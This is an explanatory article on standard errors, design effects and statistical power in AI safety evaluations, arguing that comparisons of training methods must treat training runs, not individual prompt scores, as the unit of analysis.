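# Standard errors and statistical power in AI safety evaluations that score many prompts per training run

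## Runs, prompts and why scores from one model are not independent

Researchers test the safety of language models largely by giving them prompts and scoring the responses. A *safety evaluation* of this kind might measure how often a model helps with a harmful request, or how often it agrees with a user who is plainly wrong. Researchers also use these evaluations to test changes to training, by training some models with a change and others without it and comparing their rates of bad behaviour. It is easy to misjudge how much data such an experiment has produced.

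In an invented example, a team trains three models with a new method meant to make them less willing to endorse users' false claims, and three with the ordinary method, using a different random seed for each run. It then gives all six models the same 500 prompts, and a grader scores each response 1 if it endorses the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary models endorse the claim in 24%, 30% and 36% of their responses, an average of 30%. The new models do so in 19%, 27% and 29%, an average of 25%.

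The sample size could reasonably be counted as 3,000 or as six. If it is 3,000, the five-point improvement is about three times its likely error and looks solid. If it is six, the improvement is roughly the same size as its likely error and is weak evidence. The team presumably wants to know whether the method would help the next time somebody used it, and for that question the sample size is far closer to six.

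### The terms

A *training run* is one execution of a training procedure from start to finish, with its own random choices. A run can start from a blank model, but teams often start from an existing model and train it further. A *checkpoint* is the saved weights of a model (the numbers that training adjusts) at one moment of a run. One run can produce dozens of checkpoints, but the team in the example evaluates only the last one from each run. An *arm* is the set of runs that receive the same treatment. The example has two arms of three runs each.

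A *prompt* is the text the team gives the model. Models usually pick each successive piece of a response by a weighted random draw, so the same checkpoint can answer the same prompt differently each time. Each answer is a *sampled response*, and its *score* is the number the grader gives it. The *run-level rate* is the average of all the scores from one run. The example has 3,000 scores and six run-level rates.

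The *standard error* of an estimate measures how much the estimate would typically vary if somebody repeated the study, so it depends on what is repeated. The team could put 500 new prompts to the same six models, or it could train six new models, and these give different standard errors for the same five-point difference. If all 3,000 scores were independent, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points. The standard error computed from the spread of the six run-level rates is about 4.6 points.

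A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. With plenty of independent data, a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With six runs it extends about 2.8, because so few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard error. So the team could report an improvement of between 2 and 8 points if it treats the scores as independent, or between −8 and 18 points if it treats the runs as independent, which includes the possibility that the method makes things considerably worse.

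A *false positive*, or *type I error*, occurs when a test indicates an effect that does not exist. Researchers conventionally set their tests to produce false positives 5% of the time when there is no effect. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size, and the *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. If the 3,000 scores were independent, the minimum detectable effect would be a little under 5 points. If runs vary as much as these six suggest, it is about 17 points, so the new method would have to lower the rate from 30% to about 13% for this experiment to detect the change reliably.

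Finally, the *unit of assignment* is the thing that receives the intervention or the control as a whole. The team could not train a model by the new method for prompt 17 and by the ordinary method for prompt 18. Each run got one method or the other, and all 500 of its scores came along with it. The unit of assignment is therefore the run. (Had the team been testing a safety instruction pasted in front of each prompt, it could have assigned the instruction prompt by prompt, and the unit would have been different.)

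### What varies, and what averages out

Four things could have gone differently in the example without any change to either training method.

One source of random variation in the scores is the training run itself. A training procedure typically shuffles its data, and it may set some weights at random before it starts. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, early random draws also help determine what it learns from later. A second source is the team's choice of prompts, because these 500 represent a much larger set that somebody could have written. The third is the sampling of responses. The fourth is the grader, whether a person or another model, who may mark the same borderline answer 1 on one occasion and 0 on another.

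These sources of error don't all affect the comparison equally. Random variation in sampling is independent for each response, so it largely averages out over 500 responses, as do a grader's occasional mistakes. A grader's consistent leniency doesn't average out, but it shifts both arms in much the same direction, unless one arm has picked up a writing style that the grader scores more generously. An unusually tempting prompt raises the scores of all six models, so much of its effect cancels when the team subtracts one arm's score from the other's.

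The run's random choices are different because all 500 scores share one set of them. Suppose the order of its data happened to give the third ordinary run a habit of opening its replies with a phrase of agreement, after which the model tends to endorse the claim. Every response comes from the same weights, so this habit can affect the score on a prompt about vaccines and also on one about medieval history. Someone who had seen that run's first 100 scores could predict that the next 400 would be worse than the average for its arm. The scores are not independent in the sense that some of them help predict the others, which can happen even when the prompts are unrelated.

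Writing more prompts would do little to reduce the run-level standard error. With 500 prompts, the team knows the third run's rate of endorsing false claims, about 36%, to within a standard error of about 2 points; with 50,000, it would know it to within about 0.2. But the gap between that run and the one at 24% is mostly not measurement error, so it would remain. In the example, eliminating all the noise from prompts and sampling would lower the run-level standard error only from about 4.6 points to about 4.3. The remaining uncertainty is about how other runs would behave, and the team can reduce it only by training more of them.

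### The same mistake in older fields

None of this is peculiar to AI. Several disciplines have made the mistake, and most of them took a while to stop.

Educational researchers faced the same problem with pupils grouped in schools. In 1940 Everet Lindquist published a textbook with an analysis of 3,646 pupils from 24 schools. *The impact of EF Lindquist's 1940 text Statistical Analysis in Educational Research* (Klar and Donner, 2004, James Lind Library) reports that methods that ignored the differences among schools overstated the precision of the average score by a factor of four. Lindquist concluded that the size of the sample depended on the number of intact groups, not the number of pupils. Educational researchers were still arguing about this forty years later.

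Survey statisticians had a related problem. Interviewing ten households on one street is cheaper than interviewing ten scattered across a country, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the tenth interview on a street adds less information than the first. It is an error to apply the formulas for a simple random sample to a clustered one. Leslie Kish, whose *Survey Sampling* (1965) became a standard text, gave the name *design effect* to the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Trial designers still use Kish's correction. *Nurse-to-family telehealth for pediatric transfers*, the protocol for a pilot trial with 120 expected participants, applies it. The trial has six hospital sites, three of which receive the intervention, so it has the same layout as the team's comparison of three runs with three. The protocol also widens the confidence intervals, because their degrees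 of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the noise) come from the number of sites and not the number of patients.

In psychology, the problem was with the test items. An experimenter who wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs might show subjects 20 of each. If the analysis treats those 40 words as *fixed*, as though they were the only words of interest, a significant result holds only for those words. The psychologist Herbert Clark called generalising from them to all nouns and verbs "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 paper of that name. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that tests which accounted for chance variation only among subjects, or only among words, could in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the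 intended rate. Clark's point also applies to the 500 prompts. Even with a hundred runs per arm, a team would have shown only that its method works on those prompts, unless its analysis also accounted for the choice of prompts.

Medical researchers met this problem in trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment, often because people in the same place would otherwise share it. Vaughan (2017), in *I Have Randomized by Clinic; Now What?*, says that before 1978 researchers usually ignored the correlation within groups and analysed the individuals. Cornfield (1978), in *Randomization by group*, called it "an exercise in self-deception" to randomise by cluster and then analyse the data as if individuals had been randomised. NIH's *Cluster Unit Randomized Trials*, a training chapter, repeats the remark and extends it to calculating the sample size as if individuals were independent.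 Ignoring the clusters in planning makes a trial too small to detect the effect, and ignoring them in the analysis can lead researchers to report an effect that isn't there.

The term *pseudoreplication* comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for a treatment effect against the wrong measure of noise, typically the variation among samples within one plot or pond when the treatment was applied to the whole plot or pond. One of Hurlbert's examples shows how taking more samples can then produce more false positives. Suppose a herbicide has no effect on beetles. An experimenter divides a field into two halves, which happen to hold 52 and 50 beetles per square metre, sprays one half, and counts the beetles in some sample squares from each. With three squares per half, a standard test wrongly finds an effect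 6% of the time. With thirty, it does so 16% of the time, and extending the calculation to 300 gives about 86%. The test correctly detects a difference between the two halves, but the experimenter wrongly attributes it to the herbicide. If the experimenter instead assigns many small plots to the two treatments at random, the false positive rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

Hurlbert accepted taking many samples from each unit, since they measure that unit more precisely, which is often useful. But the extra samples add no degrees of freedom for testing the treatment, and Hurlbert usually advised averaging the samples within each unit and analysing the averages. In the team's case, that means analysing six run-level rates.

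The common forms of pseudoreplication also occur in training experiments. In *simple* pseudoreplication, each treatment has one unit and many samples from it, as when an experimenter scores one new run and one ordinary run on 500 prompts each and runs a significance test on the 1,000 scores. In *temporal* pseudoreplication, the experimenter measures one unit on several dates and counts the dates as replicates, which is like counting five checkpoints from one run as five runs. In *sacrificial* pseudoreplication, the experimenter has real replicates but pools their samples, as in treating the example as 3,000 independent scores, and so loses the information about how much the replicates vary.

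To show how pooling misleads, Hurlbert made up a study of whether foxes alter the sex ratio of voles, with two plots per condition. Males are 63% and 56% of the catch in one condition, and 60% and 43% in the other. Pooling the animals makes the difference statistically significant, but only because the plot at 43% is well below the others and happened to yield far more voles than the other three combined. A test on the four plot percentages would not have misled anyone, though Hurlbert conceded that it has little power.

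Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 published field experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. Ronald Fisher, who largely founded the modern theory of experimental design, made the same mistake with a 1923 potato experiment. He tested for an effect of manure even though all the manured plots were in one half of the area.

Researchers still make this mistake. Webster, Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues (2026), in *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis render interpretations … unreliable*, criticised a trial of heat-safety education for farmworkers that allocated six work crews of 8 to 17 people each, but analysed the workers without allowing for the crews. At the critics' request, the trial's investigators reanalysed the data with crews in the model, and two of the three significant effects in one of the original analyses were no longer significant.

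## Standard errors for one fixed checkpoint

Counting prompts as the sample is sometimes the right thing to do. Suppose the team in the invented example wants to release one of its six models, the one that endorsed false claims in 19% of its responses. Users will talk to that model and to no other. It makes no difference to them that another run of the same method came out at 29%, so variation between runs is not a source of error for this decision. The team does need to know how the model will behave on prompts it hasn't tried, and 500 prompts answer that fairly well. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 22%. (If the team picked this model because it scored lowest, the 19% is probably a little flattering, and the team should check it on fresh prompts.)

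### What the claim is about

The right standard error depends on the claim. A source of variation counts as error if it could have come out differently without changing what the claim is about.

| Claim | Sampling of responses | Choice of prompts | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint, on these prompts | error | fixed | fixed |
| This checkpoint, on prompts like these | error | error | fixed |
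| The training procedure, on prompts like these | error | error | error |

Measuring performance on only the prompts tested suits a fixed checklist, such as 50 requests that a company insists its model must refuse. For most other purposes, the prompts represent those that users will write. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the fixed set *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider universe of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. The usual standard error formula is for generalized accuracy. It gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy, as NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, illustrates with a set of science questions. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not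 for generalized accuracy. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that real users write quite different prompts.

The table has no column for the grader because whether the grader counts as fixed also depends on the claim. It is fixed if the team only cares how often this particular grader gives a 1, but the choice of grader is another source of error if the team cares how often the model actually endorses falsehoods. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models classify 141 responses to safety prompts as safe or unsafe, varying the judges' instructions and settings. Disagreement between judges about particular responses made up 44% of the total variance, and the ordinary standard error was 43% too small. Adding prompts removes only part of this error.

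### The basic formula

Current practice largely goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Miller treats the $n$ questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary set, and tries to estimate the model's average score over that whole set. The score on question $i$ is

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the average the model would get if somebody asked it question $i$ endlessly, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one particular response. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the average score $\bar{s}$ is

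$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}.$$

For scores of 0 and 1, the standard error is almost exactly $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, and the 1.8 points above is $\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.81/500}$. It accounts for both the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses, since both contribute to the spread of the scores.

The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. The $x_i$ belong to one checkpoint, and another run of the same procedure would have produced different ones, perhaps higher on nearly every prompt. All of Miller's formulas hold the trained models fixed in this way, which is reasonable because Miller was writing for people who compare finished models.

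### Related prompts

Questions often come in groups. A reading-comprehension test may ask 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller's *clustered* standard error allows for this by working with group totals:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

$D_c$ is the sum of the differences between each score in group $c$ and the overall average, with scores below the average counted as negative differences. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the differences add up to a large positive or negative total, and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the differences partly cancel, and the standard error is close to that of the basic formula.

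Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three public evaluations. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each school maths problem in several languages. The last column, calculated from Miller's figures, gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would have given the same precision.

| Evaluation | Questions | Groups | Basic SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Effective sample size |
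|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

So RACE-H is equivalent to nearly three times as many independent questions as DROP, even though it has barely a third as many questions. It has only three or four questions per passage, and scores within a passage also seem to be less similar than in DROP. For groups of equal size $m$, the design effect is $1+(m-1)\rho$, where the *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ is the share of the total variance of scores that lies between groups.

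Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on real results. The standard deviation of a model's average score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 maths problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. Using a $\rho$ of 0.74 estimated from separate questions, the formula predicted a 2.8-fold increase, but the increase on the held-out questions was 3.5-fold. Most of the gap closed once Qiu accounted for drawing templates without replacement from a small pool. A safety team that writes ten scenarios and has a model rephrase each of them 50 times should expect a similar effect, and might learn little more from its 500 prompts than it would from ten. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, so that all versions of a question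 stay together.

The right grouping isn't always obvious. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), grouping a large benchmark's questions by its 14 subjects multiplied the variance of the difference between two closely ranked models by a median of 1.9, but by 31.5 for one pair whose gap came mostly from a few subjects. That correction is right if the claim treats the 14 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects. If they are the only subjects of interest, a repeat of the study would use the same 14, and the differences among them wouldn't count as error. With a set of competition maths problems, Qiu found that ordinary 95% intervals captured the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, but 99% of the time when the mix stayed fixed.

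Clustering also needs a fair number of groups. In Qiu's tests, intervals from resampling whole groups contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. For coding tasks, they contained it 53% of the time with two software repositories and never with one, because a single group contains no information about how groups differ.

### Several responses to one prompt

A team can also ask the same prompt several times. Suppose it gives one model each of 300 prompts five times, and the model complies with the harmful request in 20% of the 1,500 responses. If the responses were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/1500}$, or about 1.0 percentage point.

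But suppose the model always refuses 210 of the prompts, always complies with 30, and complies half the time with the other 60. For 240 of the prompts, the second to fifth responses just repeat the first. The total variance of a score, 0.16, splits into 0.11 from differences between prompts and 0.05 from randomness in the responses. Taking five responses divides the 0.05 by five and leaves the 0.11 alone, so the standard error is

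$$\sqrt{\frac{0.11 + 0.05/5}{300}} = 0.020,$$

or 2.0 points, twice the naive figure. The 1,500 scores are worth 400 independent ones. A single response per prompt would have given 2.3 points, so the extra 1,200 responses bought very little, whereas 1,500 different prompts would have brought the standard error down to 1.0. For a claim about these 300 prompts alone, only the randomness in the responses counts, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.05/1500}$, about 0.6 points. The naive figure is therefore wrong for both claims about the checkpoint.

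The practical rule is to average the responses to each prompt, then put the 300 averages into the basic formula. Repeats reduce the variance more when the model's responses to the same prompt vary more. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two responses per question then cut the variance by a third, and adding more can cut it by at most two-thirds in total. Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the differences between questions.

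Refusals are probably closer to the invented case than to Miller's. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from each of four small open models, across several temperatures. Between 72% and 82% of the prompts, depending on the model, got the same label every time. Larsen emphasises the rest and argues that testing each prompt once is unreliable, which is true for judging whether a particular prompt gets through. But one response per prompt gives a good estimate of the average rate over hundreds of prompts, provided the team samples at the temperature users will get. Larsen computes the confidence intervals with the 876 prompts as the sample, not the 17,520 responses from each model.

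### Comparing two checkpoints

When two models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends subtracting their scores prompt by prompt and applying the basic formula to the differences $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

Pairing improves precision more when the two models' scores on the same prompts are more strongly correlated. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language account of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores. If the two models have equal standard errors, correlations in this range make the paired standard error 16% to 45% smaller than the unpaired one, without any extra data. If some prompts are related, the team can apply the clustered formula to the score differences.

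Even with pairing, Miller calculates that an evaluation needs about 970 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power, under the favourable assumptions of a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the responses. Sampling several responses per question helps more in a paired comparison than it does for a single model, because pairing removes some of the variation between questions, so randomness in the responses makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to under 8.

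### Small test sets

These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers shouldn't rely on it with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The failure is most obvious when a model gives no harmful responses to, say, 20 prompts, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%.

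They recommend replacing the ordinary interval with either the Wilson interval, which works well near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every rate as equally likely and updates on the scores. For zero out of 20, both put the upper limit at about 16%. With 500 prompts and a rate of 19%, the choice hardly matters, since both ends of the Wilson interval are within a third of a percentage point of the ordinary one's.

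For related questions and paired comparisons, only Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian models kept the right coverage in small samples. The comparison somewhat favors these models because the simulated data followed the models' own assumptions. But when the assumptions didn't match the data, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the ordinary ones.

Safety evaluators often have to interpret a count of zero harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1% has a less than 5% chance of producing no harmful response to 299 prompts, so a clean result on 299 prompts is decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. It is almost useless for detecting much rarer harms. Even with 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 is only slightly more likely to produce a clean result than one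 with twice that rate. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials, so it doesn't apply to 299 rewordings of one request.

Small test sets have also led to claims of progress that didn't last. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on competition maths, repeating each evaluation with 20 random seeds for sampling responses from the same checkpoint. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeats, with the largest on a 2024 competition that has only 30 questions, where one more right answer adds 3.3 points. They then re-evaluated several models that other groups had trained from one small base model using reinforcement learning. The OpenRS team had reported gains of 10 to 15% for its three models. On the 30-question test, averaged over ten repeats, those models scored 29%, 31% and 30%,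 and the base model scored 29%. Of the models trained from this base, only DeepScaleR improved significantly across the benchmarks, although reinforcement learning produced significant gains from some other starting models.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten repeats for tests this small, which reduces the error from randomness in the responses but not the error from having few questions. The base model's scores varied by 4.8 points between repeats, so averaging ten of them leaves an error of about 1.5 points. By a calculation from the same figures, having only 30 questions contributes an error of nearly 7 points, however many repeats there are. Some of that error cancels when two models answer the same questions, but it still makes conclusions from small differences doubtful. For example, one model's gain shrank by the equivalent of less than one question, from 7.6 points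 on the 2024 competition to 4.7 on the 2025 one, and Hochlehnert and colleagues take this kind of drop as a sign of overfitting.

### What later tools have taken up

Software now handles much of this. Anthropic notes that Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, can ask each question several times and average the answers before computing the standard error. Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026) combines paired tests, Wilson intervals and resampling by group in one library. When it was applied to a published ranking of nine models on about 14,000 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's formulas to more than two models. Other work uses regression models in which all responses to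 a prompt share a term specific to that prompt. Keller and colleagues do this for general benchmarks, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) does it for safety benchmarks.

Adoption is still uneven, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference post. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, tells evaluators to consider statistical power when balancing the number of questions and repeats against cost. But it doesn't cover evaluations of how models tend to behave, which is what the team in the example is measuring.

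These tools also rely on Miller's assumption that the models are fixed. The input table for evalci has columns for the question, model, score and repeat number, but none for the training run. The assumption suits rankings of finished models, but is less suitable for conclusions about how to train them, such as Hochlehnert and colleagues' conclusion that the field still lacks reliable recipes for reinforcement learning. Their evidence is about particular released checkpoints, and another run of the same recipe might have scored differently.

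In the invented example, two of the team's models endorsed false claims in 24% and 36% of their responses. By the unpaired formula, the 12-point difference has a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% interval of 6 to 18 points, which pairing would probably narrow. The interval is valid evidence that these two checkpoints differ, and a company choosing between them should take the one at 24%. But both are ordinary models that the team trained by the same method with different seeds. The calculation would be identical if one of them had come from a new method and scored the same, so the interval can't be used to tell whether a new method changed the rate.

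## How run-to-run variation enters the comparison of two training methods

To learn whether a new method changed the rate, the team needs a standard error that includes variation between training runs. It can derive one by writing each score as a sum of parts and working out which parts remain in the difference between the arms' average scores. The team can also use the result to work out how much precision it would gain from adding prompts, responses or runs.

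### The parts of a score

Number the runs in both arms together, and let $T_r$ be 1 if run $r$ used the new method and 0 if it used the ordinary one. The score of response $k$ to prompt $p$ from run $r$ is

$$y_{rpk} = \mu + T_r(\tau + w_p) + u_r + v_p + z_{rp} + \epsilon_{rpk},$$

where

- $\mu$ is the ordinary method's average rate over all the runs and prompts there could have been;
- $\tau$ is the average effect of the new method, which is what the team wants to know;
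- $w_p$ is the amount by which the effect on prompt $p$ differs from that average (the method might work well on false claims about medicine and do little for history);
- $u_r$ is the run effect, or how far run $r$ lies above or below the average for its method;
- $v_p$ is the prompt effect, which is high for a prompt that tempts every model;
- $z_{rp}$ is the run-by-prompt effect, a quirk of one run on one prompt;
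- $\epsilon_{rpk}$ is sampling noise, the luck of a single response, together with any random slip by the grader.

When scores are 0 or 1, the terms before $\epsilon$ sum to the probability that this run endorses the false claim in this prompt, and $\epsilon$ is the observed score minus that probability.

All the terms except $\mu$ and $\tau$ are random draws that average zero and are unrelated to one another. The variances of $u$, $v$, $z$, $\epsilon$ and $w$ are $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{run×prompt}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{effect}}$, respectively.

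### The variance of the difference

Suppose each arm has $R$ runs, and every run answers the same $P$ prompts $K$ times each. With a bar for an average, the two arms' average scores are

$$\bar{y}_{\text{new}} = \mu + \tau + \bar{w} + \bar{u}_{\text{new}} + \bar{v} + \bar{z}_{\text{new}} + \bar{\epsilon}_{\text{new}}$$

$$\bar{y}_{\text{old}} = \mu + \bar{u}_{\text{old}} + \bar{v} + \bar{z}_{\text{old}} + \bar{\epsilon}_{\text{old}}$$

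Both contain the same $\bar{v}$, because both arms answered the same prompts. Subtracting removes it, along with $\mu$:

$$D = \tau + \bar{w} + (\bar{u}_{\text{new}} - \bar{u}_{\text{old}}) + (\bar{z}_{\text{new}} - \bar{z}_{\text{old}}) + (\bar{\epsilon}_{\text{new}} - \bar{\epsilon}_{\text{old}}).$$

The average of $n$ independent draws has $1/n$ of the variance of one draw. Each arm averages over $R$ run effects, $RP$ run-by-prompt effects and $RPK$ pieces of noise. Subtracting two independent averages adds their variances, so each of these terms counts twice. The $w_p$ occur in one arm only, and there are $P$ of them however many runs the team trains. So

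$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \frac{2}{R}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run×prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{PK}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{effect}}}{P}.$$

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the noise term. Adding prompts reduces every term except the run variance, and adding runs reduces every term except the last.

In a hypothetical example, suppose a behaviour occurs 30% of the time, so the total variance of a score is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, with prompts accounting for 45% of this variance, noise for 40%, the run-by-prompt effect for 10% and runs for 5%. Suppose also that the method's effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

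| Runs per arm | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Scores per arm | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 1 | 2,000 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 500 | 10 | 20,000 | 7.28 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 7.25 |
| 8 | 500 | 1 | 4,000 | 5.19 |
| 40 | 50 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.88 |

With four runs per arm, collecting ten times as many scores lowers the standard error by less than a tenth of a point. Spreading the original 2,000 scores over forty runs per arm cuts it by more than half, but few teams could afford to train the eighty models this requires.

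The team doesn't need to know most of these variances. The run-level rates in one arm differ because of $u$, $z$ and $\epsilon$, so the variance of those rates estimates the whole bracket in the formula. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove this for runs that share a test set. The estimate omits only the last term of the formula.

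### The design effect and its ceiling

A cruder version of the formula ignores the fact that runs share prompts. Besides the rate, it needs only the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is the correlation between two scores from the same run and equals the run variance divided by the total variance $\sigma^2$.

Add up $m$ scores from one run. The variance of the sum contains $m$ variances, each $\sigma^2$, and $m(m-1)$ covariances between different scores, each $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the run's average:

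$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}_r) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The first factor is the variance for $m$ independent scores, and the bracket is the design effect. The effective sample size of one run is therefore

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

which can never exceed $1/\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.05, no run is worth more than 20 independent scores. Fifty scores from it are worth about 14, 500 are worth 19.3, and 5,000 are worth 19.9.

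If each arm has four runs with 500 scores per run, a 30% rate and the same $\rho$, the design effect is $1 + 499 \times 0.05$, or about 26. The 2,000 scores in each arm then carry about as much information as 77 independent scores. If all the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2 \times 0.21/2000} = 0.0145$. Multiplying by the square root of the design effect, about 5.1, gives 0.074. A reduction from 30% to 20% is therefore about seven standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, but less than one and a half after accounting for correlation within runs.

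A $\rho$ of 0.05 sounds negligible, but at this rate it means that runs of the same method differ with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The six models in the team's own experiment vary less. Their run-level rates imply a design effect of about 8 and a $\rho$ of only about 0.014, which was still enough to nearly triple the standard error. (What values real training runs produce is an empirical matter, and they differ a lot between behaviours.)

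### How many false positives this produces

In a test at the 5% level, a team reports an effect when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the team's standard error is too small by a factor of 5.1, it reports an effect whenever the difference exceeds about 0.38 true standard errors. When the method has no effect, that happens about 70% of the time.

The same calculation for other values gives these false positive rates:

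| Scores per run | $\rho$ = 0.001 | $\rho$ = 0.01 | $\rho$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| 500 | 11% | 42% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 42% | 78% | 90% |

The rates rise down each column for the same reason that more sample squares misled Hurlbert's imaginary beetle-counter. (They apply to runs with separate prompts. With shared prompts, the ones for the smallest $\rho$ are somewhat too high.)

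The table omits the number of runs because it doesn't affect the false positive rate. Training more runs shrinks the true standard error and the mistaken one by the same proportion. Knopov and Shvai found this in simulations of two methods with no true difference, using intervals that allowed for the choice of test items but held the trained runs fixed. When variation between runs dominated, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference about 53% of the time, and coverage was no better with twelve runs per method than with two.

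Pairing the scores by prompt, as Miller recommends for comparing two finished models, makes the problem slightly worse here because it removes the prompt effect from the standard error but leaves the run effect in the difference. With the invented variances above, the paired standard error is 1.1 points, while the true standard error is 7.3, and the false positive rate rises to about 77%. Pairing is a valid way to compare these eight checkpoints more precisely, but it misleads more readers who want to compare the training methods.

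Inflation on a smaller scale is probably common. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the random seed, and found that the results varied by roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually report. By the same arithmetic, an error bar that is too small by a factor of two raises a 5% false positive rate to about 33%.

### Why shared prompts are different

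Prompts create correlation too, often more than runs do. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of responses to the prompt, but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas per response. However, correcting for prompts in the same way as for runs is usually a mistake when comparing arms.

Prompts are *crossed* with arms, meaning that every prompt occurs in both, so the prompt effect $v_p$ drops out of the difference between arms. The run effect $u_r$ remains because runs are *nested* in arms, meaning that each run belongs to only one.

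If each arm had its own set of $P$ prompts, the prompt effects would not cancel, and the variance would gain a term of $2\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}/P$ that more runs could not reduce. Adding that term to a crossed experiment, in which both arms share the same prompts, overstates the error. In the design with four runs and 500 prompts, it would raise the standard error from 7.3 points to 7.6, which hardly matters. With forty runs and 50 prompts, it would raise the standard error from 2.9 points to 6.8, hiding most of the precision gained from the extra runs.

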